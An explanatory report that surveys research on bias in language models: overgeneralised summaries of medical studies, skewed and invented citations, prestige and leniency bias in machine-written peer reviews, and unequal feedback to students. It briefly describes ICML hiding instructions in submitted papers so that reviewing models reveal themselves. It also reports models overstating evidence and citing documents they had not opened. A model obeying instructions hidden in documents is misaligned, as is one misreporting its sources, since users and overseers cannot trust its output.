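In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. The sources came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

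Two researchers coded a text as generalised if it contained a generic claim, a result in the present tense, or a recommendation. One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's text described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That description omits the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

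The models received one of three requests: a plain one, one that told them to work step by step, and one that told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. Among the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did:

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
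| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee calculated overgeneralisation rates by subtracting the 20 abstracts from each total. DeepSeek's rate with the plain request was 46 − 20 = 26%, and Llama's with the accuracy request was 93 − 20 = 73%. These two rates are the ends of the study's headline range of 26% to 73%, which covers only the three worst models.

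Claude was the exception, as none of its three versions generalised significantly more or less often than the original abstracts. That does not establish that all three were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 of its 100 summaries, compared with 20 of the 100 original abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

For 100 of the full articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the probabilities differed by a smaller factor. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, the odds would have been 0.4/0.6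 = 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 3.23, or a probability of 76%, which is slightly less than twice as high.

### When a request for accuracy backfires

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the overall odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 compared with the plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again showed the opposite effect.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction did not address the problem. "The drug reduces migraines" contains no obvious inaccuracy, so a model could follow the instruction and still write it. The researchers tried only one wording, and a request to keep the past tense and name the patients studied might have worked better.

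The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most people can't lower the temperature, though, because ordinary chat windows don't offer the setting.

The newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings is the cause, since raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a careful one.

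### Whether a summary has to generalise

A summary has to leave things out, and readers usually want to know what a finding means beyond the people studied. On these grounds, Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that Peters and Chin-Yee measured faithfulness to a text, not distortion of the evidence. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious prose scientists write. Authors routinely go further in the discussion sections of the same papers, where their conclusions are broader than those in many of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as errors.

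The coding gives Grawitch's objection some force. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalisation where the abstract had none equals, in every condition, the number that changed the past tense to the present. A change of tense was therefore enough to count as a generalisation, though it may not mislead anyone. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) found that people rated "Exercise helped teens quit smoking" as no less general than "Exercise helps teens quit smoking". Only adding "some" before "teens" made a difference, and it was slight. Peters and colleagues did find that the past tense made claims seem narrower, but their sample included many scientists, and psychologists responded to the change of tense more strongly than laypeople did.

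However, many summaries changed more than the tense. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo turned a specific or quantified claim into a generic one in 51 of 200 summaries. The best reply to Grawitch is that the expert summaries also had to condense long articles for busy readers, yet they were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. Simplifying a study doesn't require widening its claims, since a qualifier such as "in adults under 60" adds only four words.

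*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues for judging a summary by whether the reader can recover the context it removes, which is a better test than length or tense. For example, "The drug reduced migraines in adults under 60" omits the size of the trial but gives an 80-year-old's doctor a reason to look further, while "The drug reduces migraines" does not.

### Overstatement by the models of 2026

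No one appears to have repeated the 2025 study directly on current models. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on its own text with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. However, this was an informal check on a single paper.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest large test. It examined research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looked for limits and counterevidence. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

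On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were scored as materially overstated (3 or more), compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The order differs from 2025, when Claude did best, but so do the task and the measure. The exact rates are uncertain because a human annotator who rescored a sample gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the grading model had scored that high.

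Two agents had opened few of the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, relying mostly on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues tried giving the agents the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that were still materially overstated:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
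|---|---:|---:|
| Original report | 29 | 61 |
| Instructions only | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents only | 23 | 51 |
| Both | 12 | 25 |

So prompts don't always backfire. These instructions worked best when the model also had the text it needed to follow them.

Models can do better when asked a specific question, which leaves less room for a sweeping conclusion than a request for a summary. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers to set questions about cancer papers, although larger models omitted more than smaller ones.

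The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* project reports that model summaries often removed hedges and strengthened causal claims, and could shift with the user's beliefs. Two doctors with opposite views of a drug might therefore get different accounts of the same trial.

### Why famous papers get cited again

A model that suggests references from memory favours papers that appear often in its training text. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists and in textbooks and blog posts, while a sound but obscure one may appear only once or twice. Each new citation makes the famous paper easier to find, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect.

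For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Of the 69,557 references they produced, 40,529 matched real publications. The median number of citations to these papers ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,132 for GPT-5-nano. Naser puts the medians for the four fields at 50 to 100 but cites no source.

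This gap exaggerates the models' bias, for two reasons. Naser's prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and such papers normally have many citations. Also, a model's typical reference should be compared with a typical reference in human writing, rather than with the typical paper in a field. Suppose nine papers have 50 citations each and a tenth has 550. The median paper has 50 citations, but 550 of the 1,000 references to these papers go to the tenth, so a reference picked at random from human writing would most likely be to that paper.

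To show that models are more biased than people, researchers have to compare model-generated reference lists with human ones. Algaba and colleagues (2025) found that models reproduced human citation patterns but with a stronger bias toward highly cited papers, according to the summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026).

Naser also found that 77% to 92% of the models' genuine references were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature overall. Fields that publish mainly behind paywalls may therefore be under-cited, however good their research is.

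### Swapping the names of authors

A model can also choose references from a list that a database supplies. A study by He tested whether authors' names affect this choice. The study took 660 articles from 22 fields and replaced the author names in their references with clearly male or female names, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then usually picked the ten most relevant references from lists of 20, 30 or 48.

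He measured bias as

bias = (m − f) / (m + f)

where m is how often the model chose a paper when it had male names, and f is how often it did so when the names were female. A score of 0 means no difference, and positive scores favour men.

GPT-4o favoured male names whenever the list was unbalanced, even if most of the names were female. In He's comparison of men and women as minorities of the same size, GPT-4o scored 0.042, which means it chose papers with male names about 9% more often (for example, 21.8% of the time instead of 20%). Claude Sonnet favoured whichever sex was in the majority, by about 4%. None of the models showed a significant bias when the list was evenly split.

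These effects are small in any one reference list, but a tool that selects references for thousands of papers could widen an existing gap. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. Deleting the names would remove the cue, although some citation research needs them.

Other evidence seems to conflict with this. According to He, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that gender, ethnicity and country biases were weaker in models' recommendations than in human citations, and in some cases slightly corrected. Both results can be true because the study by He isolated the effect of a name, while Tian and colleagues compared models' overall output with what people cite. GPT-4o could give men's papers a small advantage and still cite more women than human authors do.

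### Invented references and skewed ones

Anyone can expose a reference to a nonexistent paper by looking it up. In Naser's audit, the share of references that failed to match a publication ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But about 58% of these failures were probably real papers whose details the model had got slightly wrong, and only 6% resembled no known publication.

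A skewed reference list passes a check for fabricated citations because all its papers exist. A reader can detect the skew only by comparing the list with what the model could have cited, or by comparing many such lists.

Reducing invented references may worsen the bias toward highly cited papers. When at least three models independently suggested the same reference, it was genuine 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% when only one model did. Naser recommends using such agreement as a filter. But models probably agree most often on famous papers, so the filter could also remove genuine but obscure work. GPT-5-mini invented far fewer references than the older GPT-4o mini, but its genuine references had a higher median citation count (1,036 against 743).

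### Prescriptions, essays and systematic reviews

A doctor who reads only Llama's sentence on dulaglutide might prescribe it to a teenager partly for weight loss, although the trial found no effect on body mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee warn that such summaries could lead to unsafe or inappropriate treatment, but they measured the models' wording and did not measure its effect on prescribing. The ratings by laypeople and scientists are closer to evidence of harm because they show that the wording of a finding changes how widely people think it applies.

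A student may be less able to spot the problem. If she reads in a summary that "people overestimate" something, she may present it in her essay as a law of human nature, even though the study tested only a few hundred volunteers. A list of famous references can also make a question seem settled if it leaves out the newer or less well-known papers that challenged the famous result. He and Naser measured which references the models chose, not what students learned from them.

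Skewed citations could do the most harm in a systematic review, which tries to find every study on a question and often combines their results. In a hypothetical example, ten trials of equal size have tested a blood pressure drug. Four famous trials found an average drop of 8 points, and six obscure ones found a drop of 3. The average across all ten is 5 points, but a review that relied on a model's memory might include only the famous four and report 8. Neither He nor Naser tested how skewed references change a review's conclusion. Reviewers can avoid much of this risk by searching databases themselves and hiding the authors' names before a model screens the results.

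## Prestige bias in machine-written peer reviews

Some language models give the same paper a higher score when its author appears to work at a famous university. They can also favour senior authors and those with long publication records. The effect on the score is usually small, and two studies found no significant effect of affiliation. Models also tend to give higher scores to papers that another model wrote or polished, and hiding the authors' names can't remove that bias.

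### How much reviewing models do

Some reviewers use models for reading and polishing, and some have a model write the whole review. Conferences differ in what they allow. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), ICLR 2026 let reviewers write reviews with models, while NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, prohibited models for the main reviewing tasks. ICLR also uses models to screen papers before review. In 2025 it tried a tool that commented on reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

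Estimates of the share of peer reviews written by machine depend on what counts as machine-written. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on ICLR reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and on imitations by a DeepSeek model. It flagged almost nothing from 2022 and 2023, which suggests few false alarms, but it may miss text by other models. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used a looser standard. They used each review's vocabulary to estimate how much of it came from a model, and counted every review above 15%. Pangram separated fully generated reviews from those with any machine involvement, and Kim and colleagues applied its detector to a sample of ICML reviews.

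| Reviews | Source | What the detector counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| *Nature Communications*, 2025 | Shen and Wang | Machine-generated | 12% |
| ICLR 2025 | Shen and Wang | Machine-generated | 20% |
| ICLR 2025 | Sharma and colleagues | Over 15% machine text | 27% |
| ICLR 2026 | Pangram | Fully machine-generated | 21% |
| ICLR 2026 | Pangram | Any machine involvement | Over 50% |
| ICML 2026, models banned | Kim and colleagues | Machine-generated or mixed | 48% |
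| ICML 2026, limited use allowed | Kim and colleagues | Machine-generated or mixed | 63% |

*Nature Communications*, the only journal in the table, has the lowest share, but it is growing quickly. The same detector flagged just 1.7% of the journal's reviews in 2024.

To catch reviewers who broke the ban, ICML also hid instructions in each paper telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its output. This method flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews, and ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it had caught. The method works only if a reviewer uploads the paper and leaves both phrases in the review, so 1.5% is a minimum.

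### The same paper from different authors

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. They left each paper unchanged and altered one detail about its author at a time. To vary affiliation, they used eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as Savannah State University and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. The models wrote a short review and gave a score from 1 to 10.

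All nine models favoured the highly ranked institutions, although most comparisons ended in a tie. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each version of the author received the higher score, for papers that ICLR had accepted. The author is at a lower-ranked institution in every row below the top one.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
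| High- v low-ranked institution | 25.2 v 7.4 | 15.3 v 6.2 | 1.7 v 1.1 |
| 100 v no top publications | 28.6 v 7.9 | 52.4 v 0.0 | 19.0 v 0.0 |
| Senior researcher v undergraduate | 46.0 v 6.3 | 31.7 v 3.2 | 6.3 v 0.0 |
| Male v female name | 14.1 v 14.2 | 9.7 v 12.3 | 0.8 v 1.0 |

For GPT-4o mini and Llama, the publication record mattered more than the university. But the comparison was extreme, with 100 top publications against none, and the percentages for publications and seniority seem to be based on only 63 papers each. Gender had no consistent effect across the nine models. Mistral Small, for example, favoured women at Gondar about twice as often as men (10.1% against 5.1%), while Gemini slightly favoured men at MIT.

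To see whether such gaps would change decisions, the researchers set a cutoff for each model based on ICLR's acceptance rate. Adding a low-ranked institution to papers with no author details moved 17.5% of accepted papers below Gemini's cutoff, compared with 10.3% when the institution was highly ranked. This difference of about 7 percentage points was the largest among the four models with published results. Prestige can't explain why adding a highly ranked institution moved any papers below the cutoff, so part of the movement probably reflects the model's sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

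Some models also mentioned the university in their text. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". QwQ 32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", referring to Carnegie Mellon University. Occasionally a paper scored higher when it was attributed to a lower-ranked university. QwQ gave one paper an 8 when it came from Savannah State, suggesting that it might be its authors' first submission to a top conference, and a 7 when it came from MIT.

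### Printed scores and soft ratings

A printed score doesn't show how close the model came to choosing another one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore also calculated a soft rating, the average score implied by the model's probabilities:

soft rating = Σ_i r_i × P(r_i)

Here r_i is a possible score from 1 to 10, and P(r_i) is the probability the model gives that score after writing its comments. Suppose that for a paper from MIT, a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the scores 5, 6 and 7. For the same paper from Gondar, it gives 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05. The soft ratings are

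MIT: 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.0  
Gondar: 0.35 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.05 × 7 = 5.7

If the tool always prints the most likely score, both versions get a 6. The hidden gap then won't affect the decisions of an editor who sees only that score.

The gap matters if the tool samples the score from the probabilities. The Gondar version then gets a 5 in 35% of runs instead of 20%, and each of those runs is a rejection if the cutoff is 6. Scores do vary between runs, as the Auckland study of ICLR papers showed. A gap of 0.3 could also matter if a conference ranked thousands of papers by soft rating or by the average of many runs.

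Soft ratings differed between institutions far more often than printed scores did. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B printed a higher score for the highly ranked institution in 4.3% of comparisons and a lower one in 1.5%. With soft ratings, the figures were 68.6% and 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues take this as evidence of a stronger hidden bias. However, they rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so ties were rare and a gap of 0.01 counted as much as a full point.

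Excluding ties, Ministral favored the highly ranked institution in 74% of comparisons using printed scores and 72% of those using soft ratings. Across the seven models with soft ratings, this share was lower with soft ratings than with printed scores in 12 of 14 sets of results. The soft ratings therefore show that affiliation affects many more papers than the printed scores suggest, but they don't show that the preference is stronger or large enough to change decisions.

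### A simulated editor and reviewer

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini act as both editor and reviewer for ten papers published in *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. As editor, the model scored each paper out of 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As reviewer, it scored the paper again, wrote comments and made a recommendation. The researchers combined 40 invented names with Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious universities in the same states, and ran each combination 50 times.

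The simulated reviewer recommended rejection 6.7% of the time. Showing an author's name and university lowered that rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with an anonymous paper. The rate was 0.5 points higher for a less prestigious university than for a more prestigious one, so even authors from less prestigious universities seem to have done better than anonymous ones, and the 1.7-point gap is not purely a prestige effect. The gap is also less certain than one would expect from a study with 402,500 responses, because only 500 of the reviewer's recommendations were for anonymous papers.

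The half-point difference between universities was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The evidence on quality scores is stronger. The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1% lower, which is at most one point out of 100, and this penalty remained statistically significant in the physical, biological and social sciences after a correction for multiple tests. The gap in rejection rates between women and men was also 1.6 percentage points worse for women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. All ten papers had already passed peer review, so few were close to rejection, and prestige might have more influence on weaker papers.

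To look for a cause, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same names, fields and universities. It gave authors at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and gave them tenure far more often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The CVs show that a model can associate prestige with academic success, but not that this association lowered the review scores. The gender results are a reason for caution, because GPT-4.1 nano gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, yet GPT-4o mini's editor scores were only 0.2% lower for women.

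### Two studies that found no effect

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) reports no significant affiliation bias in five open models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2. The models predicted the ranking quartile of the journal that had published each of 200 papers. Each paper appeared three times, once without an affiliation, once with the US National Institutes of Health, and once with the Walter Reed Army Institute.

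This is weak evidence that the models are fair. They guessed the right quarter at most 35% of the time, when chance would give 25%. Llama put around seven in ten papers in the second quarter regardless of affiliation, and a model that rates most papers alike can show little bias. The affiliations also differed only mildly in prestige, because Walter Reed is a well-known medical research centre.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers better evidence. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average score of 7.44 when the authors were prestigious and 7.38 when they were less so. Pixtral Large's averages were 7.13 and 7.08. Prestige also made no significant difference to how often the models found errors in flawed papers. The reviewing models in these four affiliation studies all date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

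### Human reviewers and famous authors

Human reviewers also favour famous authors. In 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* in which 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal assessed the same invented manuscript, which contained five subtle mistakes (Henry, *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*). Half the reviewers saw no names. The others saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons listed as authors, and were more likely to recommend publication. The experiment compared famous authors with anonymous ones, so it can't show how reviewers would have treated a named but unknown surgeon.

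None of the four affiliation studies had people review the same papers under the same conditions, so they can't show whether models are more or less biased than humans. The transplantation study cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5's acceptance rates for abstracts differed by 1.7 percentage points between institutions, compared with 12.5 points in a study of human reviewers. The two figures come from different abstracts and settings, so they are only weak evidence that models may be less biased. Even a smaller bias could do more harm if thousands of reviewers relied on the same model, because their errors would all be in the same direction.

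Affiliation can affect a review only if the reviewer knows it or can guess it. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS hide authors' names from reviewers, but 52.1% of medical imaging journals do not, according to *Peer review practices by medical imaging journals*. A model may recognise a paper even when its authors' names are hidden. GPT-4o mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study until the researchers changed the titles and abstracts.

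### Whether prestige is evidence of quality

A laboratory's strong record can be evidence that its work is good, and a university's name might be weaker evidence of the same thing. Howell and colleagues reply that their manuscripts were identical, so the affiliation carried no information about the work. That is true of their test, but nothing in the prompt indicated that they had assigned the universities at random. The experiment can't show how much weight a university's name deserves in ordinary submissions, where it may carry some information.

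The case for using prestige is weakest when the reader can check the evidence on the page. Reviewing a mathematical paper on game theory, QwQ 32B wrote, "Confidence is high because the author is from MIT", and added that it was not an expert in all of the material. A reader can check a proof line by line, so knowing the author's university adds almost nothing. Howell and colleagues argue that affiliation is a better indicator of research capacity in biology, which depends on laboratories, than in the social sciences, where others can often check a claim against public data. Yet GPT-4o mini's penalty as editor was larger in the social sciences (1.7%) than in biology (1.1%).

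Prestige can also discourage scrutiny. In *Journal editors' perspectives on the communication practices in biomedical journals*, an editor describes famous groups that produced many papers "of variable quality". Reviewers who recognised the names wrote short, superficial praise until the journal hid the names.

### Papers that a model wrote or polished

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had models write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. In the current version of the study, three models from 2026 reviewed both sets, with an average score of 6 needed for acceptance:

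| Reviewing model | Human papers: score | Machine papers: score | Human papers: accepted | Machine papers: accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The machine-written papers reported results that a model had predicted without running the experiments. People with graduate training in computer science compared the papers in the 15 pairs where the reviewing models had most favoured the machine-written one. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the machine-written paper in 10. This is a small sample of extreme cases, but it does not support the models' higher scores for the machine-written papers.

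Polishing papers with a model offers a cleaner test because the reported results stay the same. After a model rewrote 40% of the text in human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that rise may be deserved if the rewriting made the papers clearer.

Sharma and colleagues found no significant sign of the same preference for machine-assisted papers in real reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 when they compared reviews of the same paper. Overall, machine-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did and machine-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points. Comparing reviews of the same paper reduced this difference to 0.10 points. They attribute most of the original difference to general leniency towards weak papers, among which machine-assisted papers were over-represented.

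Other evidence supports leniency as the explanation. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews on its own, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, regardless of how human reviewers rated it. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that scores in Pangram's ICLR data averaged 4.4 in fully machine-written reviews and 4.1 in human ones, even though papers with more machine-written text scored lower overall.

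The ICML experiment does not rule out this leniency, even though the choice of policy made almost no difference to scores. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis in which machine-assisted reviews scored the same papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews did. Among the reviewers ICML assigned to a policy at random, Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. Use differed by only about 13 percentage points, so an effect of 0.14 would move the average score by about 0.02 points, well within the experiment's margin of error of 0.07.

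Leniency could also affect the final decision. Up to 49% of the summaries that area chairs wrote for ICLR 2025 contained substantial machine-written text. Given the same reviewer scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the summary was machine-assisted. The area chairs were probably not just copying a model's verdict, because GPT-4o on its own accepted only 19.1% of a sample of papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5% of them.

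Li and colleagues also found that the three reviewing models gave lower scores to papers that expose the faults of AI models, such as audits of bias. They scored these papers 0.31 to 0.48 points below papers proposing new methods that human reviewers had scored the same.

A preference for polished prose would reward authors for using a model, even at a conference that hides their names. A paper that would have scored 5.8 could gain 0.25 points from polishing and pass a cutoff of 6. If the conference has a fixed number of places, another paper would then be rejected, perhaps one with better results that was written without a model.

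## Unequal praise and criticism in feedback to students

Language models can be too lenient with school essays, as they can with research papers, and more lenient with some students than others. Four models tended to praise an essay when researchers told them the student was Black or female, and commented more on evidence and argument when told the same essay was by a white or male student. For students learning English, the models focused on grammar. Giving the models only a student's name had smaller effects. No one appears to have measured whether these differences affect what students learn, but research on human teachers suggests they could.

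### How human teachers soften their comments

Positive feedback bias means giving some students more praise than their work merits because of the group they belong to. Feedback withholding bias means leaving out useful criticism for the same reason. Psychologists first described both in people.

In an experiment led by the psychologist Kent Harber, 113 white teachers at American middle and high schools commented on a poorly written essay, believing that the student would read their comments. Some thought the writer was Black, some Latino and some white. Teachers gave more praise and less criticism if they thought the writer was Black or Latino, according to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* When they thought the writer was Black, only teachers who lacked support from colleagues and administrators showed this bias.

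A score that subtracts criticism from praise can't show whether evaluators are praising more or criticizing less. In *The Feedback Withholding Bias*, Croft (2011) therefore had people highlight the good and bad passages of an essay separately. In the second of two studies, participants gave a Black author about as much positive feedback as a white author, but less negative feedback. The gap in negative feedback was largest among people who wanted to avoid looking prejudiced but had little personal motivation to avoid prejudice.

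### Why kind comments can do harm

A student whose feedback stops at "Great start!" may feel encouraged, but she won't know that her second paragraph contains no evidence. A classmate who is told about the same fault can fix it and avoid it next time. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found praise in all 35 pieces of model feedback it analysed. It also cites research in which praise lowered students' motivation, mainly when it concerned their ability rather than their effort.

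The student can't tell that anything is missing, because she sees only the comments on her own essay, and any comments a friend shares are about a different one. Few students complain about praise, though they might complain about unfairly harsh comments.

Teachers can be kind to students and still criticise their work. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns et al., 2014) reports three randomised experiments on how to give minority students critical comments they would trust. The approach, known as wise feedback, combines criticism with high standards and an assurance that the student can meet them. A summary titled *Wise feedback* reports that it made students more likely to revise an essay and improved their final drafts. The summary also describes an earlier experiment in which this combination worked better than softening the criticism with praise.

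### The same essay with twelve descriptions

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested how a description of the student affects a model's comments. The study used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old). Half discussed whether a school should require community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is natural.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on every essay 13 times, once for each prompt, producing 31,200 sets of comments. One prompt did not describe the student, and each of the others added a single sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class."

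The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common under one description compared with another. A word's odds are the number of times it appears divided by the total count of all other words. The difference between the logarithms of its odds in two sets of comments is 0 if the word is equally common in both.

Rare words can produce large differences by chance, so the method adds an allowance to each count, based on how common the word is in both sets together. The allowance pulls the two odds closer to each other. Dividing the remaining difference by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, gives a z-score:

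odds_1 = (y_1 + a) / (n_1 + A − y_1 − a)

z = (log odds_1 − log odds_2) / √[1/(y_1 + a) + 1/(y_2 + a)]

Here y_1 is the word's count in the first set, n_1 is the total number of words in that set, a is the allowance for the word, and A is the sum of the allowances for all words. The odds for the second set have the same form.

Suppose "powerful" appears 80 times in 100,000 words of comments for one group and 40 times in 100,000 words for another. Adding an allowance equal to the word's combined count, 120, to each count gives 200 and 160. The difference in log-odds is then about 0.22, compared with 0.69 without the allowance, and z is 2.1. A word that appears four times in one group's comments and twice in the other's also has a difference of 0.22, but its z is only 0.5.

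Tan and colleagues kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. To reduce chance findings, they kept only words that met these thresholds for more than one model. They also removed topic words such as "alien", then listed the 20 words with the strongest scores.

### Praise for some, grammar for others

The table gives examples from these lists. The researchers compared English learners and students with learning disabilities to students they had not described at all.

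| Student described as | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | powerful, great, experience | evidence, claim, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English | evidence, claim, reasoning |
| Asian | White | respect, academic, culture | evidence, counterargument, unclear |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy | explain, example, data |
| English learner | No description | verb, vocabulary, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
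| Learning disabled | No description | great, let's, simpler | analysis, argument, reasoning |
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | spelling, error, unclear | compelling, strengthen, nuanced |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, love, interesting | structure, clarity, nuanced |

The comments show how the models used these words. GPT-4o told a supposedly Black student, "Your personal story is powerful!" It advised a supposedly Asian student to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail", and suggested that a supposedly Hispanic student add "family responsibilities" as an example. Llama 3.1 told a girl, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while GPT-4o asked a boy for more evidence from the article. GPT-3.5 wrote about how community service could benefit "girls like us".

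Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism. The word lists support this best for Black students, whose feedback included "should", "unclear" and "evidence" less often. The researchers did not count the faults identified in each set of comments, so the lists can't show how much less criticism these students received.

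The models' feedback differs in part from that of human evaluators. In earlier experiments that Croft describes, white evaluators praised a Black student's ideas more than a white student's but corrected the mechanics of their writing equally. In the models' comments, the words "evidence" and "grammar" were both less common for Black students than for white ones. English learners and low-achieving students received plenty of corrections but less help with their arguments. For example, GPT-4o described capitalization to an English learner as "an important rule in English grammar".

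The researchers measured the size of these shifts by calculating what share of the words in each set of comments came from a group's 20 words, after excluding topic words and very common ones. Describing the student as Black raised the share from 1.0% to 2.9%. For English learners it rose from 4.9% to 8.7%, but for girls only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Part of these increases comes from the method, because the researchers chose the words from the same comments in which they then measured them.

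The lists for race and sex also depended heavily on the assignment. Only 24% to 38% of their top words matched between the community service and Mars essays, compared with 63% to 72% for the lists on learning needs and motivation. Near-synonyms explain some of the mismatch, but a model commenting on a chemistry report might still express a racial stereotype differently or not at all.

### When the model sees only a name

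Tan and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Names typical of Black Americans made the words associated with Black students more common. Female names and names typical of minority groups slightly increased the words associated with learning disabilities and low motivation. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the descriptions.

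That is somewhat reassuring for a teacher who pastes in an essay with only a name at the top. But names are an unreliable guide to race, so part of the reduction may occur because the model doesn't recognise the student's race. The larger risk is software that adds a description of the student without the teacher typing one. The Hechinger Report notes that many school platforms already store students' language status and past achievement, which a connected AI tool could use.

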